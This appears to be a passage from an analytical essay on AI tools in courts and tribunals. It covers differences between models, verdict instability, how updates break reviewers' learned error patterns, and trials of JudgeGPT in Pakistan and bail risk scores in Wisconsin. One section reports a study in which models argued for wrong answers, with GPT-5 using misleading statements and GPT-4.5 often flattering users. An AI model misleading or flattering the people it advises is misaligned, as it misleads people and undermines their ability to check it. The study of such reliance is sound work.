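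Both of those rounds are now old, and the overall marks could hide a decline in one or two of the ten areas.

Moving to a different company's model can change the result more than an update does. In the discrimination case that Liu used, average damages against an ordinary company ranged from $8.5 million with Claude Sonnet 4 to $24.3 million with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the same facts, every model awarded more against a prestigious company, by a factor of about 1.6 to 3, compared with a human benchmark of 3. Liu ran each version of the case only about ten times per model, and individual awards varied widely, so the exact averages deserve little weight. Still, the gap between models is large enough that changing supplier could matter more to the parties than many of the points their lawyers argue.

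### Whether departing from the rules is a strength

Posner and Saran resist giving a type of case to GPT-5 even if it gets the law right every time and judges do so about half the time. In a passage from *Judge AI* quoted in Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), they call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. They add that GPT-4o decided much as the students did. They argue that GPT-4o must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

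The comparison with students is a weak argument. Students lack experience in most of what judges do, so they can be worse judges overall and still follow precedent better in a written exercise. The argument also assumes that the professionals made the better decisions, which is the point in dispute.

The argument about bad results is more serious, but the accident case gives it little support. If judges departed from a rule out of compassion, we would expect them to do so more often when the party who benefits deserves it. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions. They did find some bias in favour of plaintiffs, under both the rule and the standard. A defendant who loses because of that bias gains nothing from the judge's freedom to depart from the law, and couldn't have predicted the result by reading the law.

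Some of the judges' departures from the law may not have been mistakes. Posner and Saran counted every departure as an error, to match the original experiment, but they acknowledge that a judge who applies a loose standard may be using discretion that the law allows. This explanation is much weaker for judges who departed from a fixed rule.

Cynthia Norton, a chief bankruptcy judge in Missouri, describes another way to deal with a bad rule. In her conversation with the law professor Nancy Rapoport, she says that if the law and evidence compel a bad precedent, she will "hold [her] nose and do it". She may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the appeal court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers early that they may get a result they regret and suggests they settle. Her approach makes clear both what the law requires and what she thinks of it, and a higher court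 can act on her criticism.

A tool that applied the same rule a thousand times would produce consistent results, but people might not learn that the rule was bad. The operator could ask it to flag harsh outcomes, though someone would still have to read the flags and have the power to act on them.

The weight given to a model's score should therefore depend on the question. Whether it is too late to claim on an unpaid invoice has a fixed answer, and both sides benefit from knowing it in advance. There is a strong case for giving that step to a model that is right every time. But the law leaves it to judgment whether a builder took reasonable care, so a score for following the rules measures only part of what the parties want from a decision-maker on that question.

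### When there is no agreed answer

Many disputes reach a hearing because both sides have a reasonable case, and tests on such contested questions give much less reassuring results than the accident case did. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) includes a new analysis of how often GPT-4.1 changed its verdict when a researcher reworded the question 2,000 times. In two of five scenarios, the verdict changed at most 1.8% and 3.0% of the time, and in a third, 2–9%. In the other two, the rates were 28–52% and 31–47%, which approaches a coin toss.

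Scholars disagree about what such instability means. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) finds that experiments by people who want judges to use language models gave brittle and frequently arbitrary results, and concludes that the models aren't ready for judges' chambers. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a study in which a researcher named Chen sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found the answers inconsistent over time. *Generative Gap Filling* points out that all five of its scenarios came from the most contested questions that appeal courts face. People disagree about such questions too. On one set of them, the typical survey respondent differed from the average human answer by 21 to 23 percentage points, and three language models differed from it by 19.7 to 24.1.

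The instability could be useful. An operator could put the same question to the tool in 20 wordings and send the case to a person if the answers differ. This would catch some close cases, but others may still reject an answer that stays the same across all 20.

*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity arises and damages would fully compensate the other side. On economically identical facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Lawyers and economists have long argued over this question, so neither answer is simply an error that a later version will correct. An operator who chooses one of these models also takes a side in the argument, perhaps without knowing it.

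The law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that people should in principle accept software as a judge if it could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing contests and its operators could protect it against hacking. This test doesn't need a correct answer to compare against, and it suits courts, which already ask readers to accept decisions on the strength of their reasons. But a model that can write a winning opinion for either party would pass without giving anyone a reason to trust its choice of winner. In a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner raised a related objection, that a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision. He also thinks that human judges' published reasons often differ from their real ones.

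*JusticeAxis* (2026) tries to score judgment itself. It treats a good decision as lying between rigid application of rules and discretion without legal grounds, and it compares each model's answer with three references written by lawyers. This is closer to what people want from a judge than a count of correct rulings. But the score depends on which lawyers write the references, and a model that matched one group might not satisfy another.

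Posner said in the lecture that if a case could go either way, he would rather have a person toss the coin, because people can then argue about the result. Someone who shares that view could accept that GPT-5 applies the law better than most judges and still object to letting it decide. A higher score for the next version wouldn't change their mind, because the objection has little to do with accuracy.

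## What an update does to the person who checks the tool

Most procedures that use AI tools keep a person involved, so the outcome depends on both the tool and its reviewer. Reviewers who know a tool's weaknesses can make up for them. An update can make this knowledge outdated, so even a more accurate tool can lead to more wrong decisions.

### How a reviewer learns where to check

A reviewer with a full caseload can't redo all of the tool's work, because then the tool would save no time. Suppose a small-claims tribunal uses a tool to draft decisions on unpaid invoices. After a few months, the tribunal member who reviews the drafts notices that the tool is reliable when there is a signed contract but often misreads agreements made by text message. She starts opening the messages in every such case and signs the other drafts after a quick read. She has learned the tool's error pattern, meaning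 the kinds of case this version tends to get wrong.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes this process. The tool recommends an action for each case. The person accepts the recommendation or does something else, then finds out how well the decision turned out. Over many rounds, the person forms expectations about which recommendations to trust.

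Those expectations apply to one version of the tool. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a tool that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts the wrong predictions because she has stopped checking them for that group. The tribunal member would be in the same position if a new version read text messages well but took the wrong date from scanned invoices.

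### The compatibility score

An accuracy figure can't reveal this problem, because it counts how many cases a version gets right and not which ones. Bansal and colleagues therefore proposed a compatibility score: of the cases the old version got right, the share that the new version also gets right. In symbols,

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

where h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one and x is a case. A equals 1 if a version's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The top of the fraction counts the cases that both versions get right, and the bottom counts those that the old version got right. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

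Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 claims right. The reviewer knows which 200 it gets wrong and checks and corrects those, so all 1,000 claims are decided correctly. The new version gets 850 right and has a compatibility score of 0.90, so it still gets 720 of the original 800 right but gets the other 80 wrong. The remaining 70 of its 150 errors are among the 200 claims that the old version also got wrong.

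| | Old version right | Old version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version right | 720 | 130 | 850 |
| New version wrong | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the reviewer still checks the same 200 claims, she corrects the 70 old errors and misses the 80 new ones. The tool's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the share of claims decided correctly after her review has fallen from 100% to 92%.

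The 80 new errors are all in drafts that the reviewer signs after a quick read. But in the claims she checks, she now finds 70 errors instead of 200, so she may reasonably conclude that the tool has improved and that she can check less.

The example assumes that the reviewer knows the old error pattern perfectly, corrects every error she checks, and learns nothing about the other claims. It also assumes that both versions receive the same claims and that each claim has one right answer. Real reviewers miss some errors. If she misses a share *m* of the errors in the claims she checks, 200*m* wrong decisions get through before the update and 80 + 70*m* afterwards. The update therefore makes the joint result worse if she was catching more than about 38% of the old version's errors (*m* below about 62%), and the better she knew that version, the more it worsens the result. If she was catching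 fewer, the update helps despite the new errors.

A score of 0.90 isn't unusually bad. If the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's, the score would equal the new version's accuracy, 0.85, and there would be 120 new errors.

If the reviewer has time for only 200 checks, her old list is still the best place to look, because 35% of the claims on it are wrong after the update, compared with 10% of the rest. If she moved 50 of those checks to a random sample of the other claims, she would find about five new errors and miss 17 or 18 on the list. She would still have reason to do this, because she expected no errors outside the list, and finding five would show her that the pattern had changed.

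### An experiment with a game

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on paid online workers, who played a game in which they labelled objects as defective or not with help from a tool called Marvin. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so nobody could become good at the task itself. But the workers could learn when Marvin was wrong, for instance on blue squares.

A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. The worker could instead choose "compute", which always produced the right label but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning the error pattern.

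The game lasted 150 rounds, and an update at round 75 raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one group, Marvin kept making errors on the same kinds of object. In a second group, the update was compatible, meaning that it narrowed the errors, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, and added no new ones. In the third, the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to make errors on objects on which the workers had learned to trust it.

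Workers with the incompatible update did worse than they would have with no update, even though their tool had become more accurate. Compatible updates improved results. A few new errors could outweigh a five-point gain in accuracy partly because each wrong acceptance wiped out the earnings from four right ones. A worker who knew the old pattern perfectly would earn 3.2 cents a round. If she kept to it after an update with a compatibility score of 0.90, she would earn half as much.

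This experiment is the origin of the idea. It is good evidence that the effect can occur, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a tribunal. The researchers designed the incompatible update to break the workers' expectations, and the workers lacked the expertise to notice errors themselves, whereas a judge can read the contract. The disruption was also temporary, because the game showed the workers the outcome of every round, which let them learn the new pattern.

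Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining produces new errors. They trained classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions. For recidivism prediction, which estimates whether a convicted person will offend again, the compatibility score was 0.72 for a simple statistical model and 0.53 for a neural network, meaning that the new network got nearly half of the cases wrong that the old one had got right. The scores were 0.66 and 0.63 for credit risk, and 0.40 and 0.76 for deaths in hospital. Yet all six new versions were better than the old ones by the usual measure of performance.

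These scores probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary update. Going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is a very large change, and a classifier trained on so few examples gets some cases right by luck, so a better version won't necessarily get those cases right too. The scores also come from small predictors from 2019, not language models. But they show that a developer who trains only for accuracy can't assume an update will keep the answers the old version got right.

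### Training that penalises new errors

A developer can make the survival of old right answers part of the training. Normally, a training program adjusts a model to reduce a penalty, called the loss, which depends on how wrong the model's answers are. Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

new loss = L + λ · D

L is the ordinary penalty for every error. D is the same penalty, counted only on cases that the old version got right. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much extra penalty these new errors carry. If λ is 0, training is unchanged, and if λ is 1, a new error carries twice the penalty of an old one.

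In tests on the same three tasks, the first increases in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, while pushing compatibility close to 1 could reduce it considerably more. Training the new version to imitate the old one's outputs worked less well, because the old version was less accurate and its confidence estimates were less reliable.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) points out that a new error matters to a reviewer only if it occurs in the cases that reviewer sees. It describes a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a tool's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% on face moles. The doctor may accept more wrong advice because she doesn't notice the change, or she may notice it and stop trusting the tool altogether, losing its better advice on everything else.

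Their remedy was to give extra weight in training to the cases a particular user handles. In data on students' answers to exercises, this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average, and by more than 300% for one user. The gain was small on recidivism data. That data didn't identify individual users, so they tuned the versions to defendants' race instead, which a court could hardly defend. Even tuning to individual reviewers would be awkward in dispute resolution, because two people with identical claims could get different drafts depending on who would check them.

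Most operators in this field couldn't use either method on a rented language model, since the model's maker does most of the training. But they can use the compatibility score to compare versions before they install one. They could also explain the changes to reviewers, but Bansal and colleagues doubt that this will always be practical. Updates may come too often to keep retraining busy professionals, and a single update can change the error pattern in many places, often in ways that can't be summarised in terms a person can follow.

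### Relearning when the answers are visible

If nobody can tell reviewers what has changed, they have to find out from experience. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) measured how quickly people can do this in favourable conditions. They studied confidence scores, the percentages that some tools attach to their answers. A reviewer can use these scores to decide which answers to check, but the scores may be higher or lower than the tool's record justifies, and the reviewer then has to learn what they really mean.

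In the experiment, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw a tool's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The tool was right half the time, and participants learned immediately after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly.

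Between the first ten trials and the last ten, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with a standard tool, from 55% to 87% with an overconfident one, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. A fourth group used a tool whose confidence was reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong. Their accuracy rose from 42% to only 69%. By the study's criterion, 44% of this group failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

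People can therefore learn fairly quickly to discount an overconfident tool. But no participant's tool changed partway through, and judging from the study's settings, such a change could lead people to accept many more wrong answers at first. With the standard tool, the best rule was to accept answers with more than 50% confidence. Someone who followed this rule would accept only about 2% of the tool's wrong answers. If an update replaced the standard tool with the overconfident one and the person kept the same rule, they would accept about half of the new tool's wrong answers.

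Reviewers may also carry expectations from one kind of work to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images, with different accuracy on each task. Participants who rated the system's accuracy ten points higher than others did at the end of one task expected it to be three to four points more accurate at the start of the next. A reviewer who has found a tool's case summaries reliable may therefore trust its draft decisions too much. The experiment didn't test whether expectations carry over between versions of a tool, but this seems at least as likely, since the work is the same and the screen usually looks the same.

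Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. The benchmark was

new belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

where p is the person's starting belief about the tool's accuracy, and S is the number of past cases that this belief is worth. The tool then gets c cases right and f wrong. Someone who starts at 80% with a weight of 10 cases, and then sees two errors, should move to 67% (8 / 12).

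This formula also shows why long experience can be a handicap after an update. Suppose a reviewer has seen the old version get 400 of 500 claims right, and the new one then gets ten in a row wrong. If she follows the formula, her estimate of the tool's accuracy falls only from 80% to 78% (400 / 510), because the formula counts all 510 claims as if they came from the same version. She should give the old version's record much less weight, but she can do that only if she knows the tool was updated.

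### When feedback changes nothing

The finding that people learn at half speed combines two different responses. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the 7,200 trials from the first experiment. In 67.3% of them, participants reported the same belief before and after the feedback. When they changed it, they moved it about 95% as far as the benchmark implied. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they had expected.

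The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a person learned nothing, since people round their answers and some may get tired of moving a slider. But the participants who never changed an answer in all 30 trials began about as far from the system's true accuracy as everyone else and ended further away, so their answers didn't stay the same simply because their expectations were already correct.

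The reanalysis separates three ways feedback can fail. The person's belief may stay the same, change too little, or change without affecting what the person does. The remedy depends on which failure occurred. A tribunal member who doesn't know that the new version misreads dates needs to hear about it. If she knows but still signs the drafts, another warning probably won't help much, and the operator might do better to display the original invoice beside the date.

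There is also weak evidence that an obvious mistake makes people pay less attention to a tool's next piece of advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations about images, participants sometimes received advice that contradicted their firm beliefs and barely changed them. On the next task, they revised their beliefs in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% of other cases. Almost all of this gap disappeared when the analysis accounted for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations.

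### Relearning when nobody reveals the answer

Judges and arbitrators seldom find out as quickly as these participants whether they were right to accept a tool's output. Few parties appeal, so many wrong decisions go unchallenged, and arbitrators hear even less about their mistakes than judges do.

If one in ten of the people harmed by the 80 wrong decisions in the earlier example appeals successfully, the reviewer learns of eight errors in 1,000 claims. The news will probably arrive months later, and the appeal court may not say whether the tool contributed to the errors. Li and Steyvers's participants saw about 25 wrong answers in a session of roughly nine minutes. A reviewer who handles 1,000 claims a year would need about three years to learn of that many, and by then the operator will probably have changed the version again.

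*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then received advice on five of them from a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in each of the first four conversations with some participants, and always to argue for the wrong answer with others.

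The third experiment gives the clearest comparison, because the researchers decided at random which of its 420 students would receive feedback. The fifth question was always one that the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, 21% gave in to a model that had been wrong every time, compared with 67% when it had always been right. Among students without feedback, who couldn't see the model's record, 48% gave in when it had always been wrong and 38% when it had always been right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

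In the second experiment, students received no feedback, and the fifth question was one each student was unsure about. The consistently wrong model persuaded 89% of students and the consistently right one 90%. Yet when asked how often the model had been incorrect, students gave the wrong model 4.0 on a seven-point scale and the right one 3.0. They seem to have had some suspicion they didn't act on, which fits the third kind of failure in *The Belief Update Gate*.

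Trust also tended to start high and fall when people saw errors. If reviewers treat a new version the same way, they will rely on it most in its first weeks, before anyone knows what kinds of errors it tends to make.

These experiments differ from the review of a draft decision because the models were trying to persuade, the conversations lasted at most five minutes, and the students had no documents to consult. A reviewer who opens the file can get immediate feedback on a date, a sum or a missing message, though not on whether a builder took reasonable care. But she gets this feedback only on the drafts she checks, and she chooses those based on her old expectations.

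Expertise should help as well. Across the four experiments, people who were right and confident were harder to mislead. The researchers' statistical model predicts that a language model would mislead 82% of people who had the right answer but were only 50% sure of it, and 60% of those who were 90% sure. An experienced judge may therefore resist a tool's mistakes on familiar points of law better than its mistakes about facts that are new to her.

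Jones and colleagues also had to switch models, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, because GPT-4.5 was no longer available for their fourth experiment. When GPT-4.5 had to defend a wrong answer, it admitted the mistake in 4.6% of conversations on the questions that the fourth experiment kept. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations. It flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, but used misleading statements more often when it argued for a wrong answer. The participants were different too, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a user who had learned to press GPT-4.5 until it backed down could not have relied on that method with GPT-5.

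### Judging whether the new version is better

A reviewer who knows about an update may assume that it is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people can tell whether it is. In the experiment, 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the system used the corrections to select a new version of the agent. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse.

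One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the new version took over automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw them on the board where they had just made their corrections, another on a random board, and the last on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

When the new version was worse overall, people who saw the board they had corrected chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, slightly below chance, while those who saw the most contrasting board chose it 72.7% of the time. But people were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of demonstration, and those who saw the familiar board felt they better understood how their corrections had changed the agent. Reviewers' satisfaction with a demonstration is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them.

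When a supplier shows a court how its new version handles the error the court complained about, the court sees a case it already knows. It would learn more from claims on which the two versions disagree. In the worked example, one version is right and the other wrong on 210 of the 1,000 claims, and 80 of these are new errors, which the old version did not make. A reviewer who checked 40 of the 210 at random would expect to find about 15 new errors, compared with about three in 40 claims picked at random from the full 1,000.

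Comparison is harder in disputes than in grid games, because there is often no agreed answer to score the two drafts against. But the reviewer would at least know which kinds of claim had changed and could check those first.

None of these experiments involved judges or arbitrators facing a real update to a tool they used at work. Solomon and colleagues came closest to studying an update that people had to assess for themselves, but their participants were laypeople who typically spent about 25 minutes on the whole study. A judge knows the law and could catch some new errors without feedback. She may also have relied on the old version for a year, which would leave her with older habits to unlearn than any participant had.

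## What human review and training achieve in working courts

Two randomised trials measured the effects of judges' tools on real cases, which the laboratory experiments could not do. In Pakistan, researchers gave judges a chatbot for legal research and drafting. In Wisconsin, they showed a judge a risk score in some bail cases and withheld it in others. Neither trial tested how judges cope when a tool is updated.

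### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report in *Courts of Tomorrow* on a trial of JudgeGPT, an assistant they built with the country's judiciary for its trial courts, which hear civil and criminal cases. The trial included 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges.

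JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes for matching keywords. It passes the ten best-matching passages to the model, which writes an answer with footnotes that link to them. This makes invented cases less likely and easier to spot, but the model can still misread a real one.

The researchers divided the judges at random into three groups:

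| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, plus assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the output against its sources. The other two groups also attended lectures, so just taking a course can't explain a difference between the groups.

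The researchers report that after 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those with general training had sent fewer than 50. Giving judges an account was not enough to get most of them to use the tool regularly.

Members of the control group could also use ChatGPT, and about 55% of those who answered the follow-up survey said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The figure was about 13 points higher for judges with targeted training. The trial therefore compares a court's own tool with whatever judges had found for themselves, not with work done without AI.

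### The estimate of 6.3% more cases

Pakistan publishes case counts for each district but not for each judge. The researchers therefore calculated what share of a district's judges they had assigned to targeted training in March 2024, and looked at whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases that year. In simplified form, they assumed that

cases resolved = district's usual level + national change that year + β × share of judges trained

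where the last term applies only to 2024. They also adjusted for the numbers of judges and vacancies.

They estimated that a district would resolve 9,239 extra cases a year (β) if all its judges had the tool and the targeted training. In the median district, a fifth of the judges had both, which gives 9,239 × 0.20 = 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201 cases.

This estimate relies less on the randomly assigned groups than the headline suggests, because the general-training and control groups didn't start until February 2025, after the period covered by the court records. It therefore can't show whether judges with targeted training resolved more cases than judges who only had access. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without training. That is true of how much judges used the tool, but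 nobody has yet tested whether it is true of the number of cases resolved.

Volunteers started in random order, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not random. If well-run districts had more volunteers and would have cleared their backlogs faster even without the tool, the formula would count the difference as an effect of the tool. When the researchers checked for this bias, they found that districts with more trained judges had resembled the others before the trial, and that the estimate stayed positive when they left out one region at a time.

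The size of the effect is harder to accept. A β of 9,239 is 32% of the average district's cases, so each trained judge there would have to resolve about a third more. Yet these judges logged in only about 1.5 times a week. Resolved cases nationally also rose from 3.3 million in 2023 to 5.0 million in 2024, a far larger change than the one the researchers were trying to detect. If some districts had a larger rise than others for reasons unrelated to the training, the estimate could be well off. The paper's summary statistics also give, without explanation, a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share can't exceed 1.

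The trial is good evidence that the tool and the training didn't slow the courts down, but weaker evidence that they sped the courts up by 6%. The researchers' claim that courts saved about $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the 6% estimate, because it values the extra cases at the salaries of the judges who would otherwise have had to decide them.

### Appeals and the quality of judgments

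Resolving more cases is an improvement only if the decisions are as good as before. At median exposure, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, from an average of about 19. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that the decisions did not get worse.

Appeal rates are a weak measure of correctness. Many people with good grounds never appeal, losers can appeal against correct decisions, and a well-written but wrong judgment may persuade a loser not to appeal. A tool that improves the writing could therefore reduce appeals without making any decision more accurate.

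Timing can also lower the appeal rate. Suppose a district resolves 10,000 cases and receives 190 appeals in a year, or 19 per 1,000. If it resolves another 600 cases in December and the losers appeal in January, that year's rate falls to 17.9. The appeals in the trial went to other judges within the same district courts. The researchers could not yet count reversals by the High Courts, which may take years. A more direct test would have experienced judges decide a random sample of the cases again without seeing the first result.

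The researchers also examined judgments that the judges supplied as coursework and may have picked from their better ones. The results on writing quality cover 259 judges at most. Readability and length barely changed. References to statutes and precedents fell by an estimated 2.9 per judgment, against a control average of 7.4, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish or rule out a real fall. A separate analysis covering 487 judges found no sign of more bias over gender or religion.

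A language model compared the overall quality of judgments that each judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later one higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group, although chance could explain the gap. Two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs each and agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%), so the model is a reasonable stand-in for a lawyer's opinion of the writing. But neither the lawyers nor the model had the case file, so they couldn't tell whether a clear and well-organised judgment had left out the decisive document.

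### What judges asked the tool to do

Unlike court statistics, the chat logs record how judges divided the work. On average, about 40% of a judge's requests were open questions about the law, 17% were for improvements to the judge's own text, 15% were for new text, and 12% were for cases or statutes. About 8% were questions about how to decide a particular case.

The researchers separately classified each request by how much of the judge's own role it handed over. In about 18% of requests, judges asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business that one of them said had belonged to their late father, and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

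Targeted training led judges to use a larger share of their prompts for editing and summarising and a smaller share for open legal questions, where GPT-4 was more likely to invent an answer. It also made judges more likely to reach the conclusion themselves and ask GPT-4 only to write the text. But judges with targeted training sent over four times as many prompts as those with general training. They therefore made more requests in total that handed a decision to GPT-4, unless the training cut the share of such requests by more than three-quarters.

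All the judges kept their formal authority to decide, and Pakistan's Supreme Court had told users of JudgeGPT to verify its references. The tool's formal role was to assist at a few steps, but a chat window accepts any request, so judges decided with each prompt how much of the work to give it. A court that wants to limit a tool to certain steps would need software that enforces the limits, or at least someone to read the logs.

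### What carries over from GPT-4

JudgeGPT's underlying models are now several generations old. The Decoder calls the productivity gains a likely minimum, because newer models write better and hallucinate less. That is plausible for individual tasks, but the trial compared judges with JudgeGPT to judges who could use commercial tools, and those tools have improved too. JudgeGPT's advantage could therefore shrink even as both groups work faster.

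Some of the training would also go out of date. The course discouraged judges from using AI for open legal questions because of a weakness in the models of the time. A model update could undermine that advice, just as it could undermine the SRA's reason for barring Garfield from citing case law. The three-week course alone lasts nearly half as long as a typical leading model stays in the lead.

Opening the footnote and reading the passage should stay useful for longer, because it works whatever kinds of error a version makes. The finding that access alone produces little use may not hold in future. Only about a quarter of the judges said at the start that they were familiar with language models, and judges who already use one every week may need less persuasion to try another.

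### A risk score at bail hearings

The Wisconsin trial tested a narrower tool in a different kind of case, but it isolates the effect of a recommendation more clearly. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied first court appearances in Dane County, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

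The researchers chose at random which of the 1,891 cases came with the recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the formula's in 30% of the half without the recommendation and about 25% of the rest, so the recommendation influenced the judge somewhat. But the rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly, whether "wrong" meant releasing someone who then misbehaved or demanding cash from someone who would have behaved anyway.

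Counting the second kind of error looks impossible, because nobody can observe how a person who had to pay would have behaved without paying. Randomisation provides a way round this. The judge's error rate is

people who would behave if released without cash bail + released people who misbehave − released people who behave

with each term as a share of all cases. The first term is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups because chance decided who was in which, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. Suppose that without the recommendation the judge releases 75 people in 100, of whom 60 behave and 15 don't, and with it releases 76, of whom 61 behave and 15 don't. The recommendation has then prevented one error per 100 cases, even though nobody knows the error rate in either group.

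Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the formula would have done on its own. They could calculate only a range for the difference between the formula and the judge, because the formula would have released some people from whom the judge demanded cash. The range was narrow enough to show that the formula would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and it was also too harsh.

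These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The formula is harsh partly because of how much risk the county chose to tolerate, and officials could change that tolerance without improving the predictions. Llama 3 is an old model that received one simple set of instructions, so its result is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

The trial fits a wider pattern. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk tools in criminal courts and finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, most of which are fairly simple statistical models. In one set of studies, pretrial tools comparing a person who will misbehave with one who won't would rate the first as riskier 64 to 73% of the time. A coin toss would do so 50% of the time, so a judge may not lose much by ignoring such a tool.

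### When the tool is more accurate than its reviewer

The more accurate a tool is, the more errors result from ignoring it. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 90% right, a reviewer working alone would get 80% right, and their errors are unrelated. Say the reviewer overrides the tool in half the cases where it is wrong and she is right, and in a tenth of the cases where it is right and she is wrong.

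| | Tool 90% right | Tool 97% right |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong, reviewer right | 80 | 24 |
| Tool right, reviewer wrong | 180 | 194 |
| Errors she corrects | 40 | 12 |
| Right answers she spoils | 18 | 19 |
| Right after review | 922 | 963 |

With the first version, she and the tool together do better than either alone. After an update raises the tool's accuracy to 97%, her review lowers the number of right answers from 970 to 963. She is as careful and skilled as before, but she has fewer errors to correct and still has many right answers she could change to wrong ones.

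*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a way to think about the difference. A judge may know something important that isn't in the tool's data, such as an expression of remorse, but irrelevant impressions and tiredness can also influence her. Overrides help when they come from the extra knowledge rather than from these other influences.

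The evidence from other fields is similar. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to beat the better of the two when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was more accurate. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions, which is a reason to expect more from a judge who edits a tool's draft than from one who accepts or rejects its verdict. However, most of these experiments predate the current models, and few of the participants had a judge's training.

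A reviewer may be worth keeping even after the tool becomes more accurate than she is, because accuracy counts every error equally and she may be most useful in rare cases where the tool fails badly. In the example, review adds seven errors per 1,000 questions, which cost $3,500 at $500 each. If the reviewer also stops one $50,000 award against the wrong company in every 10,000 cases, she prevents $5,000 of harm per 1,000 cases. A test on 500 ordinary cases would probably miss that benefit.

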